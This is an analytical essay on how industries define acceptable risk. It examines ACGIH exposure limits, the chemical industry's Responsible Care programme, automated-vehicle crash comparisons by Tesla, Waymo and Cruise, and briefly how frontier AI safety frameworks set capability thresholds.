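High limits saved companies money on controls and helped them in court. A manufacturer facing a lawsuit could argue that exposure had been below the limit and that everyone had thought the limit safe. As early as 1935, a group of industrialists planned to set up "authoritative and approved standards" for dust to use as a defence against injury claims.

Companies also had most of the data, which was an innocent reason to involve them. *The TLV Journey*, a history in *The Synergist*, a magazine for the profession, explains that scientists had evaluated very few chemicals in the early 1940s, so the committee turned to experts in industry. In 1969 Stokinger called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic". The committee would have known even less if it had shut companies out, but it could have used their data without asking their employees to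 draft the limits.

ACGIH's leaders defended the limits. Stokinger wrote in 1988 that in more than 40 years there had been no serious health effects among people whose exposure stayed at or below them. The chairman at the time, Ernest Mastromatteo, described them as health-based recommendations drawn from published science. In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) checked these claims against the human studies that ACGIH had cited. In the studies behind the 1976 limits, 17% of people exposed at or below the limit had suffered some adverse effect, as had 14% in the studies behind the 1986 limits. For example, the committee had thought a benzene limit of 25 ppm low enough to prevent serious blood changes, but it cited a study in which 6 of 47 workers exposed to an average of 18 ppm had low haemoglobin.

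Those percentages probably overstate the harm to the average worker. Researchers tend to study workplaces where people have complained, many of the groups had only about ten members, and some of the effects were no worse than a sore throat. But Roach and Rappaport also found that the limits followed the exposures measured in the cited studies, which explained 26% of the variation in the 1976 limits and 61% in 1986. They concluded that the committee had set many limits at levels that industry seemed able to achieve. This resembles Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from the risks people already run, except that ACGIH presented the result as a judgement about health.

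ACGIH's response to the criticism was weak. According to Castleman and Ziem, it cited only published literature in the next edition of its justifications, removing the references to unpublished company material, but did not reconsider the limits that had depended on that material. For 85% of the substances whose justifications it revised in 1991, nobody had reviewed the limit itself in the previous five years. Castleman and Ziem were campaigning critics by then, and others defended the committee's integrity. Hamilton's online post *ACGIH* (1996) quotes a 1990 editorial by Dennis Paustenbach, which argued that the field's founders would be considered zealots for protecting workers by modern standards.

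The limits also became stricter over time, which a committee completely controlled by industry would have had little reason to allow. Between 1945 and 1988, the limit for benzene fell from 100 ppm to 10 ppm, and the limit for vinyl chloride fell from 500 ppm to 5 ppm. Companies probably delayed some of these reductions. By 2001, American industry was attacking ACGIH as a tool of federal regulators (DieselNet, 2001).

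### The safety programme after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1988, the year it published the manual for plant managers, the industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of several trade associations and found that such codes had emerged only in industries that the public or government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

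Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Like the voluntary policies that AI developers now publish, the codes left each company to set many of its own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. A company could satisfy it by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. One board member of the association called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

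King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants had to report to EPA. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit and compared each plant's emissions with that estimate. A plant counted as dirty if it emitted more than expected, even if its total emissions were small.

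On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record at other times. This comparison removes fixed differences between firms, but it relies only on firms that joined or left during the study. Membership grew from 130 firms to just 160 between 1990 and 1996, so there was little data to draw on. The study gives good reason to doubt that the programme sped up emissions reductions, but much weaker reason to think that it slowed them.

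Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry fell by nearly 50% over the period. A typical member could have truthfully advertised a large cut in pollution under Responsible Care, but non-members had been cutting theirs too. King and Lenox found that after 1989 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-member firms and about 2 points among members. When they analysed plants instead of firms, members' improvement also clearly sped up, though still by less than non-members'. They suggested that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it.

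### Why dirtier companies joined

Members were already dirtier than similar companies in 1990, and they were concentrated in the more polluting branches of the industry. Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the participants who are worst for its average performance, as health insurance does when it appeals most to people who expect to fall ill. A polluter may expect more lawsuits, inspections and protests than a clean company, so it gains more from a membership that makes the two look alike. Once it has joined, it also has less reason to improve, a problem known as moral hazard. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) adds a third problem, free riding, because the whole industry suffers much of the harm when one company behaves badly.

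Some firms had more respectable reasons to join. Large companies, well-known brands and firms that made mostly chemicals were more likely to be members, and they had the most to lose from another company's disaster. A dirty company may also join to learn from cleaner ones. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join in later years or that clean ones left.

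Their explanation for the disappointing results begins with the fact that the programme was protecting the chemical companies' shared reputation. Fishermen who overfish soon catch less, so they have a direct interest in obeying a shared limit, but pollution hurt chemical companies mainly when it damaged their reputation. A trade association can therefore help its members by changing public perception while the pollution continues.

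### Two better tests, with opposite results

Comparing members with non-members cannot easily show whether a programme changed companies or attracted ones that were already different. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to solve this by looking for things that affected a company's decision to join but did not directly affect the outcome at a particular plant. Suppose local regulators force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. If pollution in Louisiana then changes, the programme is a likely cause. The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to its Louisiana plant.

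Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, applied this method to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of progress. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a slightly smaller sample and found no average effect in most versions of the analysis and an increase of 7–9% in several. The estimated harm therefore depends on the details of the method, but neither paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

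The accident study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found the opposite. It examined 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and estimated that membership cut them by 69.3%. To predict membership, it used the share of a company's toxic emissions that federal air rules would force it to reduce anyway. A company with a high share could join cheaply, but the equipment that cleans its exhaust gases does little to prevent explosions or falls.

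Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides about the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give the estimates for members' plants in more detail.

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Estimate without membership | Estimate with membership | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents related to the programme's codes or to process safety | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
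| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

Something is wrong with the second row, because it covers a subset of the accidents in the first row but has a higher figure. Without membership, the model predicts 6.70 of these accidents but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds. The study included just 304 accidents. The first two differences were significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

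A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Members actually had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, so the programme would have cut accidents by roughly 30%. This is more believable than 69%, though matching cannot correct for differences the researchers did not measure. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that even the smaller reduction saved $180 million a year.

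They think members reduced accidents but not pollution because the programme worked best where companies already had good reasons to act. A plant with fewer accidents has lower insurance and liability costs. Managers can prevent many accidents by being more careful, and workers have an interest in helping them. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and many of the chemicals in the emissions data were not regulated, so a company that released less of them might gain nothing.

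### Outside certification

Critics had long complained that nobody outside the industry checked members' claims. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced a voluntary review by industry peers in 1996. When the campaigners repeated their test two years later, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the required information.

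In 2002 the association announced that every member would need certification from independent auditors. Certification became compulsory from 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round and had to renew every three years. In response to King and Lenox's findings, the association said that a modern management system had replaced the codes they had studied, as quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). According to a federal report cited in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King and Lenox's research played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

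The auditors visited headquarters and plants, but they checked management systems, not results. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explain in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013) that a company had to show it had processes for setting environmental goals and assessing its progress, but did not have to meet a particular level of emissions. An honest auditor could therefore certify a company that polluted heavily.

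Two later studies compared how members' plants changed after 2005 with how other plants changed over the same years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Li and colleagues' 2014 working paper also found that membership itself no longer significantly reduced accidents between 1995 and 2010. The early benefit may have faded, or other companies may have caught up.

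The American Chemistry Council still presents third-party audits as a reason for trust. Its *Responsible Care Overview* tells readers, "Don't just take our word for it," and then points to the audits. The audits let an outsider confirm that a member has the required system, but they have not been shown to make members' plants cleaner or safer.

### The limit, the brand and the hazard

The PFOA case comes closest to a tolerance shift, because an official limit rose while the water stayed the same. In 2002 the level at which people near the plant were entitled to replacement water went from a temporary 14 ppb to 150 ppb. The change was partly due to DuPont, which asked for the review and had staff on the team, but government scientists also took part and the state endorsed the result. There is no public measurement of what residents believed about the risk before and after. Their lawsuit suggests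 that many never accepted the higher level, though the officials acting for them accepted it for about four years.

Under Responsible Care, chemical companies did not ask anyone to accept more pollution. The programme may have lowered the risk people perceived, but none of the evaluations measured public opinion after it began. There is better evidence that it impressed officials. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar programme for offshore drilling, although Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that no study had yet shown that Responsible Care or any programme like it reduced accidents.

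Givel, cited by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used formerly confidential association documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort meant to stave off regulation. If so, it did not succeed for long. According to Vidovic and colleagues, government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Officials became less tolerant of the industry's risks during the programme, though their tolerance might have fallen faster without it.

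Whether actual risk fell is usually the easiest of the four questions to answer when plants must report their emissions and serious accidents to the government. Even then, the raw figures would have misled people about both pollution and safety. After adjusting for the kinds of companies that joined, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger concluded that the programme had failed on pollution and succeeded on safety. Before adjustment, pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000 and by only 2.6% at others, according to the draft of the pollution study. Members also had more accidents, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 for non-members.

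## Automated vehicles in crash data and company comparisons

Since 2021, American companies have had to report crashes involving their automated vehicles to the federal government, so outsiders can check some of the industry's claims that its cars are safer than human drivers. Some of these claims have held up well, and others are badly misleading. Much of the difference comes from which human driving a company chooses as its baseline.

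### The 94 percent claim

For years, supporters of automated vehicles argued that human error causes 94% of crashes, so removing the driver would prevent most of them. The number comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, whose researchers investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene between 2005 and 2007. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), they assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%.

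The critical reason is often the last failure in a chain. If a driver brakes too late at a badly lit junction with a faded stop sign, an investigator may record a driver error even though better lighting would have prevented the crash. The memo warns against treating the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. The investigators did not inspect the vehicles in detail, so the vehicle faults they found were mostly visible ones, such as worn tires.

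Even if human error did cause 94% of crashes, automation might not reduce the total by that much, because machines make their own mistakes. If automation prevented 94 of every 100 crashes but caused 60 new ones, the total would fall by only 34%. The 94% figure also doesn't show how often people crash, since it could be the same whether drivers crashed every week or once a century.

For *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, examined case files from the same survey. They imagined that every vehicle drove itself, with sensors that never failed. Crashes due only to perception errors made up 23% of the total, and drivers who were drunk, ill or asleep accounted for another 10%. Automation would prevent only this third of crashes if the cars otherwise took the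 same risks as people.

An industry consortium replied that the share rose to 72% if automated cars also avoided speeding and other traffic violations, according to Fudzilla. The two estimates are compatible, because IIHS had said that the remaining crashes could still happen unless developers programmed the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Passengers in a hurry may not want cars programmed that way.

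Companies did not invent the 94% claim. Stanford CIS (2013), a law and technology centre, had already traced similar figures, from 93% to 99%, to older studies and NHTSA officials. NHTSA's website, as quoted by Vice, called human error the "one critical and tragic fact" behind the potential of automated vehicles to save lives. Others used the memo for different purposes, including a Maine resident who cited it in testimony that vehicle inspections do not make roads safer.

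In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), called the claim dangerous. Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports that she complained that Americans had come to accept nearly 40,000 road deaths a year, and that the claim relieved everyone except drivers of responsibility for them. NHTSA removed the claim from its materials within days, according to Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022). The claim exaggerated what automation could achieve, but a company that repeated it could cite NHTSA as its source.

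### Motorways and city streets

A company can also mislead people with accurate crash counts. Suppose there are 0.2 crashes per million miles on motorways and 1.0 in cities, whether a person or an automated system is driving. The system drives mostly on motorways, while people drive mostly in cities.

| | Crashes per million miles | Share of the system's miles | Share of people's miles |
|---|---|---|---|
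| Motorways | 0.2 | 90% | 30% |
| Cities | 1.0 | 10% | 70% |

The system's overall rate is (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 1.0) = 0.28 crashes per million miles. People's rate is (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.7 × 1.0) = 0.76. The system looks 2.7 times safer even though it is no safer on either kind of road. If it crashed twice as often as people on both, its rate would be 0.56, and the company could still advertise 26% fewer crashes. The remedy is to calculate the rate people would have if they also did 90% of their driving on motorways, which is 0.28.

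The fivefold gap in this example is realistic. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites Pennsylvania data in which the death rate per mile was about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. It also lists other factors that affect risk, including the car's age and equipment, the weather, the light, and the driver's age and sobriety. A new automated car on an empty street in fine weather should easily beat a baseline that includes drunk drivers, 12-year-old cars and snow.

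A poorly chosen baseline can also make an automated system look worse. Police recorded about 5.9 million American crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the second rate is the fair comparison. Using the first would understate the rate for human drivers by over 40%.

### Tesla's comparisons

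Tesla's Autopilot can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In its first quarterly safety report, in 2018, Tesla counted one crash or similar event for every 3.34 million miles with Autopilot on and one for every 1.92 million miles without it. It compared these figures with a national average of one crash every 492,000 miles. A reader could easily conclude that Autopilot was nearly seven times as safe as an ordinary driver. In Tesla's report for the second quarter of 2025, the number of miles per crash with Autopilot on was more than nine times the national average.

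Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, so the comparison has the same flaw as the worked example. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while the national figure also includes many milder crashes reported to the police. Tesla's cars are newer than average, and its drivers are not typical of the population. Tesla does count a crash against Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds before impact, which answers the common accusation that the company leaves out crashes when Autopilot switches off at the last moment.

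Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, tried to correct for some of this in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data* (2023). The crash rate with Autopilot was 43% lower than in other Teslas, but only 10% lower after he adjusted for Autopilot's greater use on freeways. Koopman and Widen cite the same study as showing an 11% increase in crashes with the feature on, after adjustment. Either way, the adjustment removes most or all of the apparent benefit.

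Koopman and Widen call one version of this problem a "risk subsidy". If automatic emergency braking makes a new car much safer and its self-driving feature makes it somewhat more dangerous, the car may still be safer than the national average. The company can then credit the self-driving feature with a benefit that comes from the emergency braking, even though a buyer would be safer with the feature off. The fair comparison is with the same car driven by a person on the same roads.

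The results also measure the combined performance of the driver and Autopilot. When the driver grabs the wheel in time to prevent a crash, the mile counts as a crash-free mile for Autopilot. This is a legitimate way to evaluate a driver-assistance feature, but it provides little evidence of how the car would perform alone.

### Product names and a jury verdict

A product's name can also be a safety claim. In July 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", since neither system could drive without supervision. In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the DMV gave the company time to change its marketing first. In February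 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and could keep its licences.

A driver who thinks the car can drive itself will underestimate the risk of looking away, which increases the danger. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

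In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility in the Benavides case and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The verdict shows that a warning to stay alert may not protect a company that has encouraged drivers to relax, but it does not show how juries generally see such cases, since Tesla won an Autopilot trial in California in 2023.

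### Waymo's figures

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. It regularly publishes comparisons with human drivers. By June 2026, these covered 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
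| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The first row means that Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its rate is 5.6 times lower than theirs, which exceeds the four-to-five-fold margin people wanted in the Chinese survey, although that margin was for deaths.

Waymo's researchers described the method in peer-reviewed papers, one of which covers 56.7 million miles. They start with police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways, then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They count Waymo's crashes regardless of who was at fault. Anyone can download the data and check the calculation against the crash reports Waymo files with NHTSA.

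About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate, which favours Waymo. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%. The adjustment is reasonable because Waymo has to report its own crashes, but the share of unreported crashes may vary between cities.

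The baseline also includes drunk drivers and old cars. That is appropriate for estimating how Waymo affects today's roads, but a careful driver with a new car needs a stricter comparison. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the gap, at least for insurance claims. Waymo has no good mileage data for sober drivers or by time of day, so those comparisons are unresolved.

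The comparison omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, because police data do not normally count untouched vehicles either. If a robotaxi stopped suddenly and caused two other cars to collide, the figures might not include that crash.

The best outside check is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers read the companies' crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, a 68% reduction. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

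Deciding which crashes a person would have reported takes judgment, but errors are unlikely to explain the whole result. The researchers counted 64 such crashes for driverless Waymos, compared with about 203 expected at the human rate. They would have had to miss more than two-thirds of the relevant crashes for the two rates to be equal.

Waymo's vehicles crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% less often in Los Angeles, but only 35% less often in San Francisco. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small.

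IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. It counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but without mileage these counts don't show which company was safer. A company with a good record has more reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo's results are poor evidence about its rivals.

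### Freeways and recalls

Waymo's 82% figure applies to surface streets. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California regulators called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and removed them from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports further faults, one of which had no fix yet.

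The ban does not contradict the crash figures, because it concerned roads that they exclude. It does show how readers can apply a headline to conditions that its evidence doesn't cover. A passenger who has read that Waymo is far safer than human drivers may take one of its cars on the freeway without knowing that the comparison excludes freeways.

A recall is limited evidence of danger, since a company may fix a fault before it hurts anyone. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin. Crash data could not have revealed that danger until a car hit a child. Regulators also need records of near misses and traffic violations, which are much harder to compare with human driving because nobody records most human violations.

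### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Crash deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet takes years to produce useful data. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to support a claim that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

If the chance of a death is p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). To claim with 95% confidence that the death rate is below p, a company needs to drive far enough that this chance would be only 5%:

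e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

Using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculated that automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 1 in 20 chance of passing this test.

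Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to this distance, but they include a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death must be included if deaths are counted regardless of fault. With one death, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 435 million miles. The right benchmark for Waymo's streets may also differ from the national rate, which includes freeways and rural roads.

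Waymo says it has too few miles to make a statistical claim about deaths, but its record on serious injuries is strong indirect evidence about them. The figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 at the human rate. In a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

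Koopman and Widen doubt that such evidence can settle the matter. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one faulty update or a citywide power cut could cause many severe crashes at once. Calculations that treat crashes as independent, such as Kalra and Paddock's, would miss this danger. Each update also changes the system, so miles driven on earlier versions may be weaker evidence about the current one.

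### Cruise before and after October 2023

In July 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, placed full-page newspaper advertisements with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". Earlier that year it had reported 54% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. This might have been good evidence about minor collisions, but it was almost useless for comparing death rates. Koopman and Widen cite a recent American average of one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, an ordinary driver would have about a 99% chance of driving a million miles without a death.

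In August 2023, California's utilities commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from the city's fire and police departments. The vote came four weeks after the advertisement, but there is no evidence that the advertisement influenced it. The companies had been seeking the permits for months and had submitted their own safety data.

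On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Koopman's *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* lists the robotaxi's mistakes. It had accelerated towards a crosswalk while the woman was still in it. It detected the first collision but did not react to the likely consequences. It then ran her over at nearly full speed, although an alert human driver might not have stopped in time either. After stopping, it moved again to pull over and dragged her underneath it, whereas a person who had just seen her go under the car would almost certainly have stayed put.

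Cruise then made the damage worse by not telling regulators clearly about the dragging. The DMV said Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise insisted it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video, but that internet problems had interrupted it at some meetings and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

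The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 the company paid $112,500 to the utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. These payments total about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. Losing its permits harmed Cruise far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

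The omission mattered because Cruise had asked the public in its advertisement to compare its cars with people, then left out of its crash report the part in which its car did much worse than a person would have done. Regulators learned about the dragging because the car had recorded it on video and more than one agency was asking questions, so a similar failure without video might have stayed hidden.

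### The case for accepting imperfect cars early

In *The Enemy of Good*, also for RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) asked whether governments should allow automated cars when they are only 10% safer than the average driver or wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled hundreds of scenarios in which the cars spread and improved at different rates. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios over the short term and in all of them over the long term, in some cases hundreds of thousands more.

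Suppose that human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year and that cars 10% safer take over a quarter of all driving. They would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. If a government waited ten years for better cars, 10,000 more people would die. The delay could make up for those deaths only if early release would have slowed the cars' improvement or made people less willing to use them later. Cruise's collapse suggests that early release can reduce later use, although the collapse did not stop Waymo from expanding.

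This is an open argument for greater tolerance, in which people would accept almost as many deaths from machines as they already accept from human drivers, in return for fewer deaths overall. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, made a similar point after the IIHS study. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that Americans expected automated cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" human drivers' record. Homendy criticised the same complacency in 2022, but she wanted people to become less tolerant of road deaths in general.

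Waymo cites the RAND study to explain why it should not wait for perfection. Its injury record is now much better than the 10% threshold, so it hardly needs the argument on city streets. A newer company might rely on the argument far more, and would have trouble proving that its cars met the threshold. To show from deaths alone that its cars were 10% safer than people, it would need roughly 22 billion miles of driving, even if its observed death rate were exactly 10% lower. So before release, a company can only predict that its cars will be 10% safer, based on simulations, test drives and minor crashes, and it profits if regulators believe the prediction.

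### Who bears the risk

Koopman and Widen accept that an automated car should be at least as safe as a human driver on average, but they do not think this is enough, because an average can improve while some people become less safe. They cite Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but the pedestrians may get no benefit from the vehicle that endangers them. Deaths could also fall by half even if every remaining victim were a child getting on or off a school bus.

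Waymo's figures partly test this objection. They show 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so there is no sign that its cars moved risk from their passengers to these groups. Koopman and Widen also worried that cautious robotaxis would brake unexpectedly and be hit from behind. According to Smart Cities Dive, IIHS found that Waymos were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers. Smaller groups, such as road workers and schoolchildren, could still be worse off. Waymo does not publish separate rates for them, which would be useful given the incidents in construction zones and near school buses.

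Koopman and Widen's other objection is that saving lives overall does not excuse negligence. If a robotaxi runs a red light and kills someone in a crosswalk, the victim's family will not care that the fleet has saved lives elsewhere. Courts do not excuse drunk drivers for having driven safely for 40 years, and Koopman and Widen want manufacturers held to the same standard. They also want companies to reduce crashes in which their cars are not at fault, since a car that is often in collisions is dangerous even if it is never to blame.

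Koopman goes further and predicts that people will judge robotaxis crash by crash, asking whether they would have avoided each one themselves. Because most drivers overrate their own skill, they would often conclude that they could have. Koopman thinks people might become more forgiving if robotaxis proved 10 or 100 times safer in fatal crashes. Judging crash by crash is a poor standard for policy because it leaves out the crashes that robotaxis prevent, which don't make the news.

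The strict and average standards conflict less than they seem to. If a car is safer overall but runs stop signs, the regulator can order a recall instead of banning the car or tolerating the fault. American regulators mostly work this way, looking for an unreasonable risk in a particular feature instead of judging the car's total record. The standards do conflict when a dangerous fault has no quick fix and withdrawing the cars would return people to driving themselves. Even then, a regulator can limit the loss by restricting only the driving that the fault affects, as California did when it took Waymo's cars off freeways but left them on city streets.

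## Acceptable risk in frontier AI safety frameworks

A regulator can compare a robotaxi's crashes with a human driver's, but nobody can make such a comparison for a disaster that AI has not yet caused, such as an epidemic started with a chatbot's help. Frontier developers try to deal with such dangers through safety frameworks, in which they decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous without extra protection. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025.

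### How a framework works

A company first chooses which dangers to track, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control over AI. For each one it sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, and tests its models against them during development. If a model reaches a threshold, the company has to protect it from theft and add safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Some companies also promise to stop development if they cannot put the safeguards in place.

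In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. It had designed them mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them, and applied them as a precaution.

A capability threshold does not set an acceptable level of risk, because the same ability can be far more dangerous in some conditions than in others. In the following made-up example, a model gives would-be attackers the same help in two worlds.

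| | Few attackers, strong safeguards | Many attackers, weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People who try to misuse the model each year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Share of those who then carry out an attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected attacks | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 years |

The risk differs by a factor of 1,000, and if a framework mentions only the model's ability, readers cannot tell which of these levels the company would accept.

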